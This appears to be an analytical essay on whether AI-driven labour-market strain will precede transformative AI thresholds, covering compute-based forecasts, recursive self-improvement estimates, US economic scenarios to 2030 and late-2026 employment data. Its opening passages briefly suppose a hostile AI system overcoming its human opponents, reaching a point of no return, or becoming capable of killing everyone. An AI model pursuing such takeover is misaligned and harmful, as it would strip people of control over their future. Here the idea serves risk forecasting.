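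Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued for watching the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, rather than economic output. AI capabilities would cause both that point and a jump in growth, but perhaps through different capabilities and with different delays. Growth would jump only after firms across the world adopted AI, while a hostile system would only have to overcome its opponents. As a precedent, he cited European colonialism. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but growth in world output didn't really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo also recorded Christiano's objection that companies develop AI products so quickly that they could deploy each generation, and speed up the economy, before a substantially better one arrived.

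The colonial example shows that an upheaval can be obvious to the people living through it, as it was in Mexico in 1600, without showing up in output statistics. Similarly, many people could lose their jobs to AI while growth stayed flat. A threshold that comes before faster growth may therefore still come after the strain.

### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

Davidson quantified the dispute by estimating how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms would profit from reorganising their work around the system and could do it within a year if they made it a priority. There also has to be enough computing power to run the systems in place of people. The measure counts what firms could automate, whether or not they do.

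He combines computing power and algorithm quality into a single quantity, effective compute. If better algorithms let a laboratory train the same system on half the chips, its effective compute has doubled. His best guess is that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20% of them.

If people do all the research, effective compute grows about threefold a year as spending on training rises, chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. A more careful model of human investment gives 12 years. If AI also does a growing part of the research on chips and algorithms, and adds to the output that pays for them, the time falls from 12 years to about five. Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with different assumptions, including that AI research is easier to automate than the rest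 of the economy, and got a median of about three years.

A tenth of the simulations gave less than ten months, and a tenth gave more than 12 years. The results depended most on how much effective compute full automation would require, and next on the factor of 10,000, for which there is little evidence. Comparisons of human and animal brain sizes suggested to him a factor of about 100, and the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggested about 100,000.

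If strain starts when firms use AI for a fifth of cognitive tasks, the warning time is the length of the climb from 20% to 100% minus the diffusion lag, so strain comes first if the climb takes longer than the lag. Davidson's own probabilities for the length of the climb, which adjust for what the model leaves out, imply the following.

| Diffusion lag | Chance that strain comes first |
|---|---|
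| 10 months | 80% |
| 3 years | 50% |
| 10 years | 20% |
| 20 years | 10% |

On these numbers, the threshold and the strain are about equally likely to come first if the lag is three years. If diffusion takes decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, the threshold should be expected first. The probabilities date from June 2023 and assume that AI reaches full cognitive automation by 2100. They cover only cognitive work, so people could still hold most physical jobs at that point.

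Davidson didn't model deployment lags, but he expected them to shorten the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to world output and AI capable of killing everyone. He thought this gap would be many years shorter than his model gives and "plausibly negative", meaning the dangerous AI could come first. Very capable AI might then remove the delays itself, so that most of its effect on the economy came suddenly, after the threshold. Coming later would not make the economic strain any milder.

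Growth figures might also give little warning of full cognitive automation. In the simulations, the median doubling time for world output five years before that point is 8.4 years, or growth of about 9% a year. Two years before, it is 2.4 years. Davidson considers this growth too fast, since the model assumes that firms use AI as soon as they can.

For a given difficulty of full automation, a wider gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them means that useful AI arrives sooner. Useful AI then speeds up research, so the threshold of full automation also comes earlier, even though the period of partial automation is longer. Warning time is short when AI does almost everything poorly until shortly before it can do everything.

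### Whether other offices come first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect mass displacement to come before transformative AI. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they first argue that formal research contributes little to growth. By official US estimates, privately funded research and development contributed 0.2 percentage points of annual productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, and public research contributed about the same. Together they account for about a fifth of the 1.9-point annual growth in labour productivity. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research staff. Companies selling AI would therefore earn far more from automating ordinary work than from automating research.

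Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI can take over research early. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks O\*NET lists for medical scientists require just abstract reasoning, and only one of those six is among the five most important. The others involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or directing long studies. An AI system that could do all this could also do most routine jobs, so they expect "a series of highly disruptive waves of automation" before explosive growth or technological progress.

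Their case about value is persuasive, but it doesn't settle what gets automated first. An AI laboratory racing its rivals may automate its own research first even if office software brings in more money. Medical scientists are also a poor guide to people who train language models, whose work doesn't involve handling physical samples. And explosive growth has to wait for firms to use AI, so strain is likely to come before that threshold even if the laboratories automate their own research first.

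Their doubts about compounding matter more for AI research, because it needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. They cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. If the elasticity between ideas and experiments were also 0.7, a run of software improvements on a fixed stock of chips would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. The weak-link formula gives a similar result. If ideas and experiments each account for half the value of research, unlimited ideas would raise research output only about fivefold. Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity between ideas and experiments in AI research, as Epoch AI concedes, and if it is 1 or more, the limit disappears.

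Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes both orders as possible. In a silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, and governments face AGI with much the same institutions as today. In a turbocharged economy, AI systems spread through many industries first. Research speeds up but still needs people, large numbers of workers lose their jobs, and AI becomes a much bigger political issue. An intelligence explosion begins in earnest only after that.

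Forethought, a research organisation, thinks the silent path is less likely than the attention it gets suggests. Today's systems seem close to being able to cause large changes, and technology rarely advances in big jumps. Firms may also adopt AI quickly once it is good enough. The evidence for quick adoption is mixed, since AI use had rarely raised productivity at the firms Yotzov and colleagues surveyed.

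Forethought also treats the order as something people can influence. Speeding up useful applications relative to the work that leads to superintelligence would move the world off the silent path. Under the timing rule, this means shortening the lag without shortening the climb. But the same coding agents serve both purposes, so a company that buys them to modernise its billing system also funds the next round of AI research.

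### The feedback loop in 2026

AI laboratories have automated a lot of their own programming. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its staff wrote their own code until 2023, then pasted in snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write entire files. Company figures reported in the news article *RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI stands for "recursive self-improvement") show that Anthropic's model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding agent, Claude Code, and that code output per person has risen eightfold.

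Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding agents internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have been 1% or less at the start, since it cannot exceed 100%.

Both companies are reporting on themselves, and both sell coding agents. Their figures measure activity rather than research results, and Demirer and colleagues found that a lot more code can lead to only a few more releases. Estimated productivity gains are smaller than the increases in code. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview reports a gain of roughly four times, and technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Both estimates come from people judging their own speed.

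In company tests of research skills, the models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours for a well-defined optimisation problem, but they rarely succeed at complex debugging. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* nevertheless predicts that the effective workforce of each leading US laboratory will grow to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, almost all of it AI. Research output would grow much less than the workforce if all those agents had to wait for the same chips.

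Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Their calculation is easiest to follow by tracing a 1% increase in research effort:

1. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have each roughly tripled every year, so 1% more effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient.
2. Algorithms that are 1% more efficient raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 0.065 points.
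3. Since coding agents arrived, each extra point has raised research productivity by about 9%, judging from the gains that engineers report. An extra 0.065 points therefore adds about 0.59% to research effort.

The first 1% leads to another 0.59%, then 0.34%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. The loop more than doubles the effect of the original effort but dies away. It would sustain itself if each point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%, because each round would then add at least as much effort as the one before. At 12%, it would still die away, but only after multiplying the original effort by about 4.5. AI could therefore speed up research a great deal before the loop became self-sustaining, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising.

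The gap between 9% and 15% is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. Other estimates of algorithmic progress range from 2.5 times a year, for the first stage of training at the largest scale, to ten times a year for the whole process. With these estimates, the same formula gives thresholds of 18% and 7% respectively. A threshold of 7% is below the estimated 9%, which would mean that the loop already sustains itself. But research effort has probably grown faster than the calculation assumes, given OpenAI's 100-fold increase, and that would raise the threshold.

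In a METR note (2026), two of the economists behind the calculation call it a loose first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out an extended, rapid acceleration. The speed of new releases wouldn't settle the question either, because the mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible and that progress can be rapid without self-amplification.

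Even a feedback loop above the threshold might speed up progress only briefly. Suppose a training run has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI reduces what one of them needs to almost nothing. Efficiency nearly doubles, then stops improving until AI gets better at the other step.

The acceleration could also be what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow. AI might improve very quickly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimising algorithms, mathematics and programming, while improving no faster than before at other work. Programmers would then lose work long before AI could do everything, so the strain would come first, at least for them.

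Revenue also links the spread of AI to its progress. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for the chips and data needed to improve it further. If laboratories depended on this income, they would have to sell AI widely before they could reach a threshold, and displacement would probably come early. For now, investors expecting future profits provide most of the laboratories' budgets. As long as that continues, the laboratories can keep advancing without waiting for insurers and hospitals to adopt AI.

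Automated research adds little to US output by 2030 in the scenarios of Korinek, Jones and colleagues. A capability threshold could still arrive early, because new algorithms add nothing to output until somebody uses them.

### What a slowdown at the frontier changes

Progress could slow if chips, electricity or capital run short. Algorithms have historically improved alongside growing computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues think such shortages may limit further growth in that power. Governments or AI laboratories could also halt the training of more capable systems.

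Either way, existing AI systems stay on the market. An insurer that bought one last year keeps adapting its work to it and hiring fewer claims staff. A delay to the threshold doesn't delay the strain from these systems, so the strain has more time to come first.

The timing rule shows when a threshold could arrive before the strain. Suppose AI would be able to do all tasks in five years, firms take five years to adopt each new ability, and strain starts when firms use AI for a fifth of tasks.

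| Course of events | Strain starts | All-tasks threshold | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | Year 6 | Year 5 | −1 year |
| Two-year halt to progress, starting in year 2 | Year 6 | Year 7 | 1 year |
| Two-year halt to progress, starting in year 0 | Year 8 | Year 7 | −1 year |
| Research continues, but each new system reaches the market two years late | Year 8 | Year 5 | −3 years |

A halt in year 2 adds two years of warning because AI can already do 40% of tasks by then, more than enough to cause the strain. When the threshold arrives in year 7, firms are using AI for those tasks. A halt at the start delays the strain and the threshold equally, so it adds no warning. The added warning therefore depends on how much strain the systems that exist at the time of the halt can cause once firms have finished adopting them.

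If research continues, keeping new systems off the market would make the gap between what AI can do and what firms use it for widen faster. The laboratory could still use its best models to build better ones, while other employers worked with older tools. The public would see a pause, but AI could reach a transformative threshold before the economy showed much strain. Restricting a laboratory's internal use as well as its sales would avoid this, though regulators would find internal use much harder to observe.

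A halt by one laboratory does little if its rivals carry on, and a temporary halt may lose some of its effect once it ends. Companies can accumulate chips and data centres in the meantime, then resume training on a larger scale and make faster progress. If they used a two-year halt to build enough computing power to do the remaining three years of progress in one, the threshold would still arrive in year 5, as it would have without the halt.

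## Scenarios for the US economy to 2030

How soon the economy comes under strain depends on how fast AI improves, how fast firms adopt it and how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a September 2026 working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek and colleagues quantify all three for the United States. They simulate the economy month by month to the start of 2030 in modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios and think none can be ruled out yet.

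Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* is a web page where readers can change the inputs. Anthropic sells AI systems, so it has an interest in the results. That interest could bias them in either direction, because customers pay for a powerful product but the public may turn on a company it blames for unemployment. The estimate of how much work AI affects today also comes from records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, commented on a draft but were not asked to endorse it. According to the page, some reviewers saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others felt the modest one understated what the data already show.

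### The inputs

The model sorts workers into two groups. About 62% do cognitive work, which AI can affect directly. Everyone else, such as builders, cooks and care assistants, does work that AI affects only through the rest of the economy.

| Input, at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the instances of those tasks for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
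| Productivity gain on each such instance | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of searching for work in the other group, relative to one's own | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| Share of missing jobs that growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

Multiplying the top two rows gives the share of all work that AI does, which is 4%, 12% or 30% in 2030, depending on the scenario. In mid-2026 the share was about 1.4%, because AI affected 14% of tasks and people used it a tenth of the times they did those tasks.

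When AI replaces the worker, the whole wage for that instance of the work goes to the machine's owner. When AI only helps, the worker finishes faster and the work gets cheaper, so customers buy more of it. In the model, the extra demand takes up half of the labour saved, and the other half is no longer needed. New tasks then give some work back to people. The modest scenario's ratio of 0.5 matches an estimate for the US economy between 1987 and 2017.

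The search inputs describe how hard it is for workers to change occupations, such as from office worker to electrician. Korinek and colleagues derived the 17% from US survey data on people who changed occupation between 2010 and 2019. They chose the lower values because managers and professionals alone would give about 9%, and because switching should be harder still when many people try it at once. Like most of the 2030 inputs, those lower values are assumptions.

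### From tasks to growth, wages and unemployment

AI's direct effect on productivity is roughly labour's share of income times the affected tasks, times their use of AI, times the gain. In the substantial scenario this is

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

where 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57, the 57% gain. Productivity therefore rises by about 3%, but GDP ends up 8.3% above the path it would have followed without AI. Most of the difference comes from investment. AI raises the return on capital, so people build more of it, and a capital stock that is 14% larger adds about five points to output.

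How much of the gain reaches workers depends on how easily the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of renting it, which makes the average wage in the extreme scenario 9.7% higher than without AI. If the stock grows by only 1%, the average wage is 9.2% lower than without AI, and with unlimited capital it is 30% higher. This is the race between automation and capital from Korinek and Suh's model, and nobody has measured how strongly capital responds in the case of AI. The assumed 3% is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but they chose it because companies can build computing power within a year or two and finance it worldwide.

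In the model, unemployment arises because pay in cognitive work falls too slowly to keep everyone employed. Each year, the cognitive wage moves halfway to the level at which employers would keep all their staff. Meanwhile, employers stop replacing people who quit, and lay off workers if that isn't enough.

About 0.63% of cognitive workers quit each month in normal times. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment shrinks by about 0.1% a month on average, so employers could make the whole reduction without layoffs. In the extreme scenario, it shrinks by nearly 0.6% a month on average. Towards the end it shrinks faster and fewer people quit because jobs are scarce, so employers have to lay people off.

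### Large gains with and without mass unemployment

| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the final year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
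| Wage in other occupations, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026, relative to the labour force | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The substantial scenario is a gradual transition with large gains. Growth is 5.4%, higher than in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom, while unemployment rises by less than a percentage point. Cognitive occupations lose jobs equal to about 0.7% of the labour force a year, close to the pace Goldman Sachs expects over ten years. The main strain is a fall in the labour share of four percentage points in four years, slightly less than its fall over the four decades after 1980.

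Compared with the substantial scenario, the extreme scenario has about four times the gain in output, five and a half times the loss of cognitive jobs and ten times the rise in unemployment. By my calculation from the table, other occupations absorb about two thirds of the displaced workers in the substantial scenario but little more than a third in the extreme one. This fits the argument that faster displacement raises unemployment more than proportionally, but it doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because the extreme scenario also assumes that switching occupations is twice as hard.

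Overall unemployment would be 11.9% during an unprecedented boom, above the annual peak of just under 10% after the 2008 financial crisis. Total labour income would be almost the same as without AI, while capital income would be 81% higher. Restoring cognitive workers' income to its no-AI level would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of the US pension and health programmes for older people. Everyone else would still be more than 20% better off, but no transfer on that scale has ever followed a technological change.

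The gains could be smaller relative to the losses. Korinek and colleagues also combine the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's job market and scarce capital. Output is then 7.2% higher, but compensating cognitive workers would use up 84% of the gain.

The unemployment rate is also an unreliable measure of strain, because it could stay low while wages fall sharply. If wages in the extreme scenario adjusted immediately, cognitive workers' pay would be 42% below its no-AI level, but only 2.6% of them would be unemployed. If wages were very rigid, their pay would be 2.8% above its no-AI level, but 24% of them would be unemployed.

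### Why the scenarios separate after 2027

Almost all the divergence between the three scenarios comes after 2027. They all pass through the same point in mid-2026. The number of affected tasks and the use of AI then follow S-shaped curves, which start slowly, steepen and level off near a ceiling. The paper's formulas give these shares of all work done by AI.

| Start of year | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
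|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| 2030 | 4.0% | 12.0% | 30.0% |

Only a fifth of the final gap between the modest and extreme scenarios has opened by the start of 2028, largely because Korinek and colleagues chose a common starting point and different end points. Even so, the same data from 2026 fit both a future with almost no disruption and one with mass unemployment two or three years later.

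By early 2028, a good measure of how much work AI does could distinguish the scenarios, because AI's share of work in the extreme scenario would be more than three times its share in the modest one. Unemployment would be a worse guide, because most of the displacement would still lie ahead and a rise of about one percentage point could have many other causes. If the extreme scenario came true, governments might therefore have one or two years between clear evidence and 12% unemployment.

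In the extreme scenario, mass unemployment comes before the all-tasks threshold. But Anthropic says this scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. If the threshold is instead the automation of AI research, it would therefore probably come before the unemployment. The model can't test this order, because it represents self-improvement only through the assumed speed of AI's gains.

### What the model leaves out

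The simulated economy never has a recession or a financial crisis, and lost wages never cause other people to lose their jobs. Adding these effects would probably raise unemployment, lower growth and bring some job losses forward, most of all in the extreme scenario. The model also leaves out the extra demand from building data centres, which would support employment while construction lasts.

The scenario also assumes no rapid progress in robotics, and the 34% wage gain outside cognitive work depends heavily on that assumption. Capable robots would raise growth further, but they would also compete for the jobs that displaced office workers are expected to move into, so pay there would rise less and unemployment would probably be higher. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they expect robots to matter more after that.

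The scenarios also leave out most of the feedback from research. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because research gets a larger budget but is still limited by physical work, and new ideas don't improve the AI itself. Korinek and colleagues say this is likely to be a lower bound, and more than one reviewer thought it might be an underestimate. Stronger feedback would mean faster growth and displacement, and probably less warning time.

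Government action would mostly reduce the disruption. Interest rate cuts and income support would lower unemployment, and limits on AI would slow both growth and displacement. Generous benefits might lengthen some job searches, but if governments respond well, outcomes would probably be better than in these scenarios.

The model is least realistic in how it treats people who change jobs. It assumes that those who find work outside the cognitive group immediately earn the full wage there, which in the extreme scenario is a third higher than it would have been without AI. Studies find that displaced workers earn 10–20% less when they return to work, with the losses concentrated among those who change occupation. Including these losses might not change GDP much, but the strain on families would be considerably worse than the table shows.

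The averages hide greater harm to some workers in the cognitive group, which includes nurses and teachers as well as programmers and clerks. If nurses mostly kept their jobs, 17.9% unemployment for the group would mean a much higher rate among programmers. The model also adds new workers to the two groups in proportion to each group's size, so it can't show graduates being hurt more than experienced staff.

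The results could be too pessimistic because the model leaves out some effects. It counts people who give up looking for work as unemployed, whereas official statistics would not. Some reviewers also doubted that occupations exposed to AI will shrink, since cheaper work can attract enough new customers to keep everyone employed.

### What the US public expects

In August 2026, the polling firm Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults what AI would be able to do by 2030 and how people would use it. Korinek and colleagues converted the answers into inputs for the model. Respondents did not forecast growth or unemployment themselves.

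The median respondent expected AI to match skilled professionals at six of eight tasks, which ranged from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. AI in the substantial scenario is less capable than that. But the median respondent also expected people to use AI for only 40% of what it can do, and expected about half of that use to replace workers. Someone displaced by AI would need eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with the three months that the survey gave as normal.

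Given these views, the model projects GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path and unemployment of 4.6%, close to the substantial scenario. The answers of the middle half of respondents imply GDP gains of 3% to 19%, and only 3,259 people answered all the questions needed for this calculation. Anthropic puts about one in ten respondents near the extreme scenario.

Cognitive workers' answers about the listed tasks implied that AI could do 71% of cognitive work by 2030, but the median cognitive worker expected it to handle only 27% of their own hours. With the lower figure, AI would affect about 17% of all tasks, which is less than in the modest scenario. Either people underestimate the threat to their own work or they overestimate what AI can do in jobs they know less well, and the survey can't show which.

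### Forecasts by other methods

Economists expect far less unemployment than in the extreme scenario, even from more capable AI. In the rapid scenario of Karger and colleagues, where AI and robots surpass people at most tasks, the median economist forecast 6% unemployment in 2030, compared with 5% if progress is slow. Without assuming any scenario, the economists thought 5% unemployment and 2.5% growth most likely, which would mean neither severe strain nor a jump in growth by 2030.

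The gap is smaller than the unemployment rates suggest, because economists expect many people to leave the labour force. They forecast 2030 participation of 61.5% with slow progress and 59.3% with rapid progress. Combined with higher unemployment, this means about 5% fewer people in work with rapid progress than with slow progress. In the extreme scenario, about 8% fewer people are in work than with no AI. Combining medians from separate questions gives only a rough estimate, but much of the apparent disagreement seems to be about whether people without jobs will keep looking for one.

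The rest probably comes from how firms use AI. Economists forecast that, with rapid progress, generative AI would assist with about 24% of working hours in 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all work and replaces the worker in nine cases out of ten. The two measures differ, but AI's reach seems similar in both, while its effect on jobs is very different. Karger and colleagues report that economists cited the diffusion lag, among other reasons, in their written comments.

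Economists forecast that labor force participation would be 2.2 percentage points lower with rapid AI progress than with slow progress at the start of 2030, and 4.2 points lower in 2050. About half of the loss would therefore come before AI surpassed people at most tasks, and the other half over the following two decades.

These forecasts deserve some caution because the survey closed in February 2026 and respondents were younger and more often European than the economists invited, although Karger and colleagues adjusted for these differences. Economists were also very unsure about the rapid scenario. Their combined forecasts give about a 14% chance that labor force participation would fall below 45% by 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

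A separate Forecasting Research Institute panel, which includes computer scientists and people in the AI industry, gives rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that its median expert expects white-collar employment to grow by 2% by then. This is close to the modest scenario, in which cognitive employment shrinks slightly relative to a labour force that grows by about 1%. If these experts are right, there will be no widespread displacement of office workers before 2030 to serve as a warning, whatever AI can do by then.

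Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a much bleaker forecast in May 2025, telling Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Karger and colleagues cite his warning that unemployment could reach 10–20% over the same period. In the extreme scenario from Anthropic's own institute, unemployment is near the bottom of that range. Even with very rigid wages it rises to only 15.2%, so none of the published simulations reaches the upper end.

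His warning implies a sudden transition. Since at least 80% of the labour force would still have jobs, severe strain would come before firms had automated most work. Whether AI could already do that work by then would depend on how long firms take to adopt it.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus also expect young people to suffer, but more slowly, with the unemployment rate of new graduates more than doubling between 2025 and 2035 (*Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*). That could be the first visible strain for years, and it would barely move the national rate, because new graduates are a small part of the labour force.

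## What the labour market shows so far, and what it cannot yet tell

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, slightly lower than in October, so the national rate shows no strain from AI. Some of the more detailed figures are less reassuring, especially those for people in their early twenties. A small effect from AI and the start of a large one would both produce figures much like these.

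### Unemployment and payrolls in late 2026

U.S. employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes these figures, also lowered its estimates for September and October by a total of 78,000 jobs, reducing September's gain from 60,000 to 3,000.

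A monthly change in payrolls has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' report for October, *The Employment Situation* (2026). So the loss of 6,000 jobs is statistically indistinguishable from no change, and the 96,000 shortfall against the forecast is also within the margin of error.

The same margin limits what the survey can show about AI. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 1.5 million US workers a year, or 125,000 a month. If none of them found new work, the loss would be barely large enough to detect in one month's payroll figure. Most of them would find work, so the effect on payrolls would take many months to distinguish from noise, and the figures would not show whether AI was the cause.

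Unemployment fell in November because the labour force shrank. It lost 178,000 people that month and about 1.04 million over the year, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November*. Economists pointed to retirements and tighter immigration, but the data don't show why people left. If all the people who left over the year had stayed in the labour force without work, unemployment would be about 4.6%, which is still low. The number of people outside the labour force who want a job fell by 547,000 in November, so there is little sign that a growing number of displaced workers have given up looking.

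People who have jobs are mostly keeping them. New claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in the last week of November, the lowest since 1969, though the Thanksgiving holiday lowered the number a little (Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026)). The unemployed are having a harder time, and Infokava's *US jobs market unexpectedly stalls* (2026) reports that 28% of them have been out of work for 27 weeks or more. The job site Indeed's research arm calls that the highest share outside a recession since 1950.

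Unemployment can stay at 4% while job searches get longer, because the rate would not change if half as many people became unemployed and each searched for twice as long. Displacement would lengthen searches, but so would employers hiring cautiously for any other reason. Job advertisements on Indeed were 7.9% higher than a year earlier, the first annual rise in more than four years, which suggests that employers may be becoming less cautious.

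Employment is moving in different directions across industries that do mostly cognitive work. Financial firms have cut 129,000 jobs since their peak in May 2025, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*. Professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, added 269,000 between October 2025 and October 2026. If AI were already replacing office workers on a large scale, both would probably be shrinking. But the financial losses average only about 7,000 a month, so an early, uneven decline across several industries would be easy to miss.

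### Job cuts that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, or 28% of that month's total, and for 142,393 since January, or about 21% (*US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German investor site's report on the count). The number of cuts blamed on AI since January is 160% higher than in the same months of 2025 (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from CFi.CN).

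Even taken at face value, these cuts amount to roughly 155,000 jobs a year, only half a per cent of the about 29 million that the economy destroys annually. If each worker needed six months to find a new job, the cuts would add less than 0.05 percentage points to unemployment.

The count also measures announcements rather than layoffs. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*), so many of those jobs will last for years. November's AI total was more than 16 times October's, which must have been about 1,300. A few large companies can move the series this much, so we can learn little from any single month.

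Employers' stated reasons are unreliable too. A company with weak sales may tell investors that AI is making it more efficient, which would inflate the count. Other companies avoid mentioning AI because layoffs linked to it anger the public. A Bloomberg column in Mint (2026) lists the euphemisms they use instead, such as "delayering", and notes that many layoffs are too small to require public disclosure. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, has predicted that companies will word their announcements more carefully, which could lower the AI count while displacement rises.

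The count also leaves out jobs that disappear when people quit and nobody replaces them. Wells Fargo's headcount fell by about 8% in a year, and its chief executive had said the bank would use attrition "as our friend". Bank of America's chief executive said in September that headcount was falling although he was "not laying off anybody". In the latest data, about 1% of US workers are laid off each month and 2.1% quit, so employers can shrink considerably without layoffs.

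Total announced job cuts fell by 41% compared with the first eleven months of 2025. More than half of that fall came from the government, where announced cuts dropped by 92% from an exceptionally high level. Excluding the government, the decline is closer to a quarter.

Until November, the companies that blamed AI for job cuts were mostly in technology. That month they also included insurers and makers of consumer goods, which matters for judging how far AI displacement has spread. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record. But Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate probably account for much of the shift beyond technology, and Challenger told Marketplace that the two companies "alluded to, if not explicitly tied" their cuts to AI. A few more months of similar announcements would be much better evidence that displacement is spreading.

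### Young workers in exposed jobs

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen have the most detailed evidence that AI is already affecting employment in the United States. They use monthly payroll records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They rank occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or help with, and compare employment in the most and least exposed occupations, by age group, within the same firm and month. This removes most of the effect of anything that shrinks the whole firm, such as customers having less money.

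In the first version of the study, from August 2025, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to the least exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations had held steady or grown. An August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", puts employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers.

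A gap of 19% doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. The gap would also be 19% if employment fell by 11% in the exposed group and rose by 10% in the comparison group. It would also have little effect on national figures. If people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs make up 1.5% of all workers, total employment would fall by less than 0.3%, even if the whole gap were lost jobs and none of those people found other work.

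In the first version, the adjustment came through employment rather than pay, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. Both patterns are what we would expect from displacement. Because the adjustment came through employment, looking only at the pay of young people who were hired would have missed the problem.

Other US studies also find that the change is in hiring. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini used résumés and job advertisements covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as having adopted generative AI if it had advertised for staff to integrate it. From early 2023, junior employment at those firms fell relative to other firms, because of slower hiring rather than more departures, while senior employment kept rising. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic,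 found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but they did find that young people had become about 14% less likely to start a new job in an exposed occupation. That estimate was only just statistically significant.

### Other explanations for the gap

Lambert and Schindler attribute the weak job market for young workers to remote work rather than AI. The two explanations are hard to separate because jobs done entirely on a computer are usually both exposed to AI and easy to do from home. Remote work could plausibly hurt beginners most, because they learn by sitting near experienced colleagues. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers who sat close to their teammates received more feedback on their code, and that junior engineers benefited most. An employer whose senior staff work from home might reasonably stop hiring people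 who need training.

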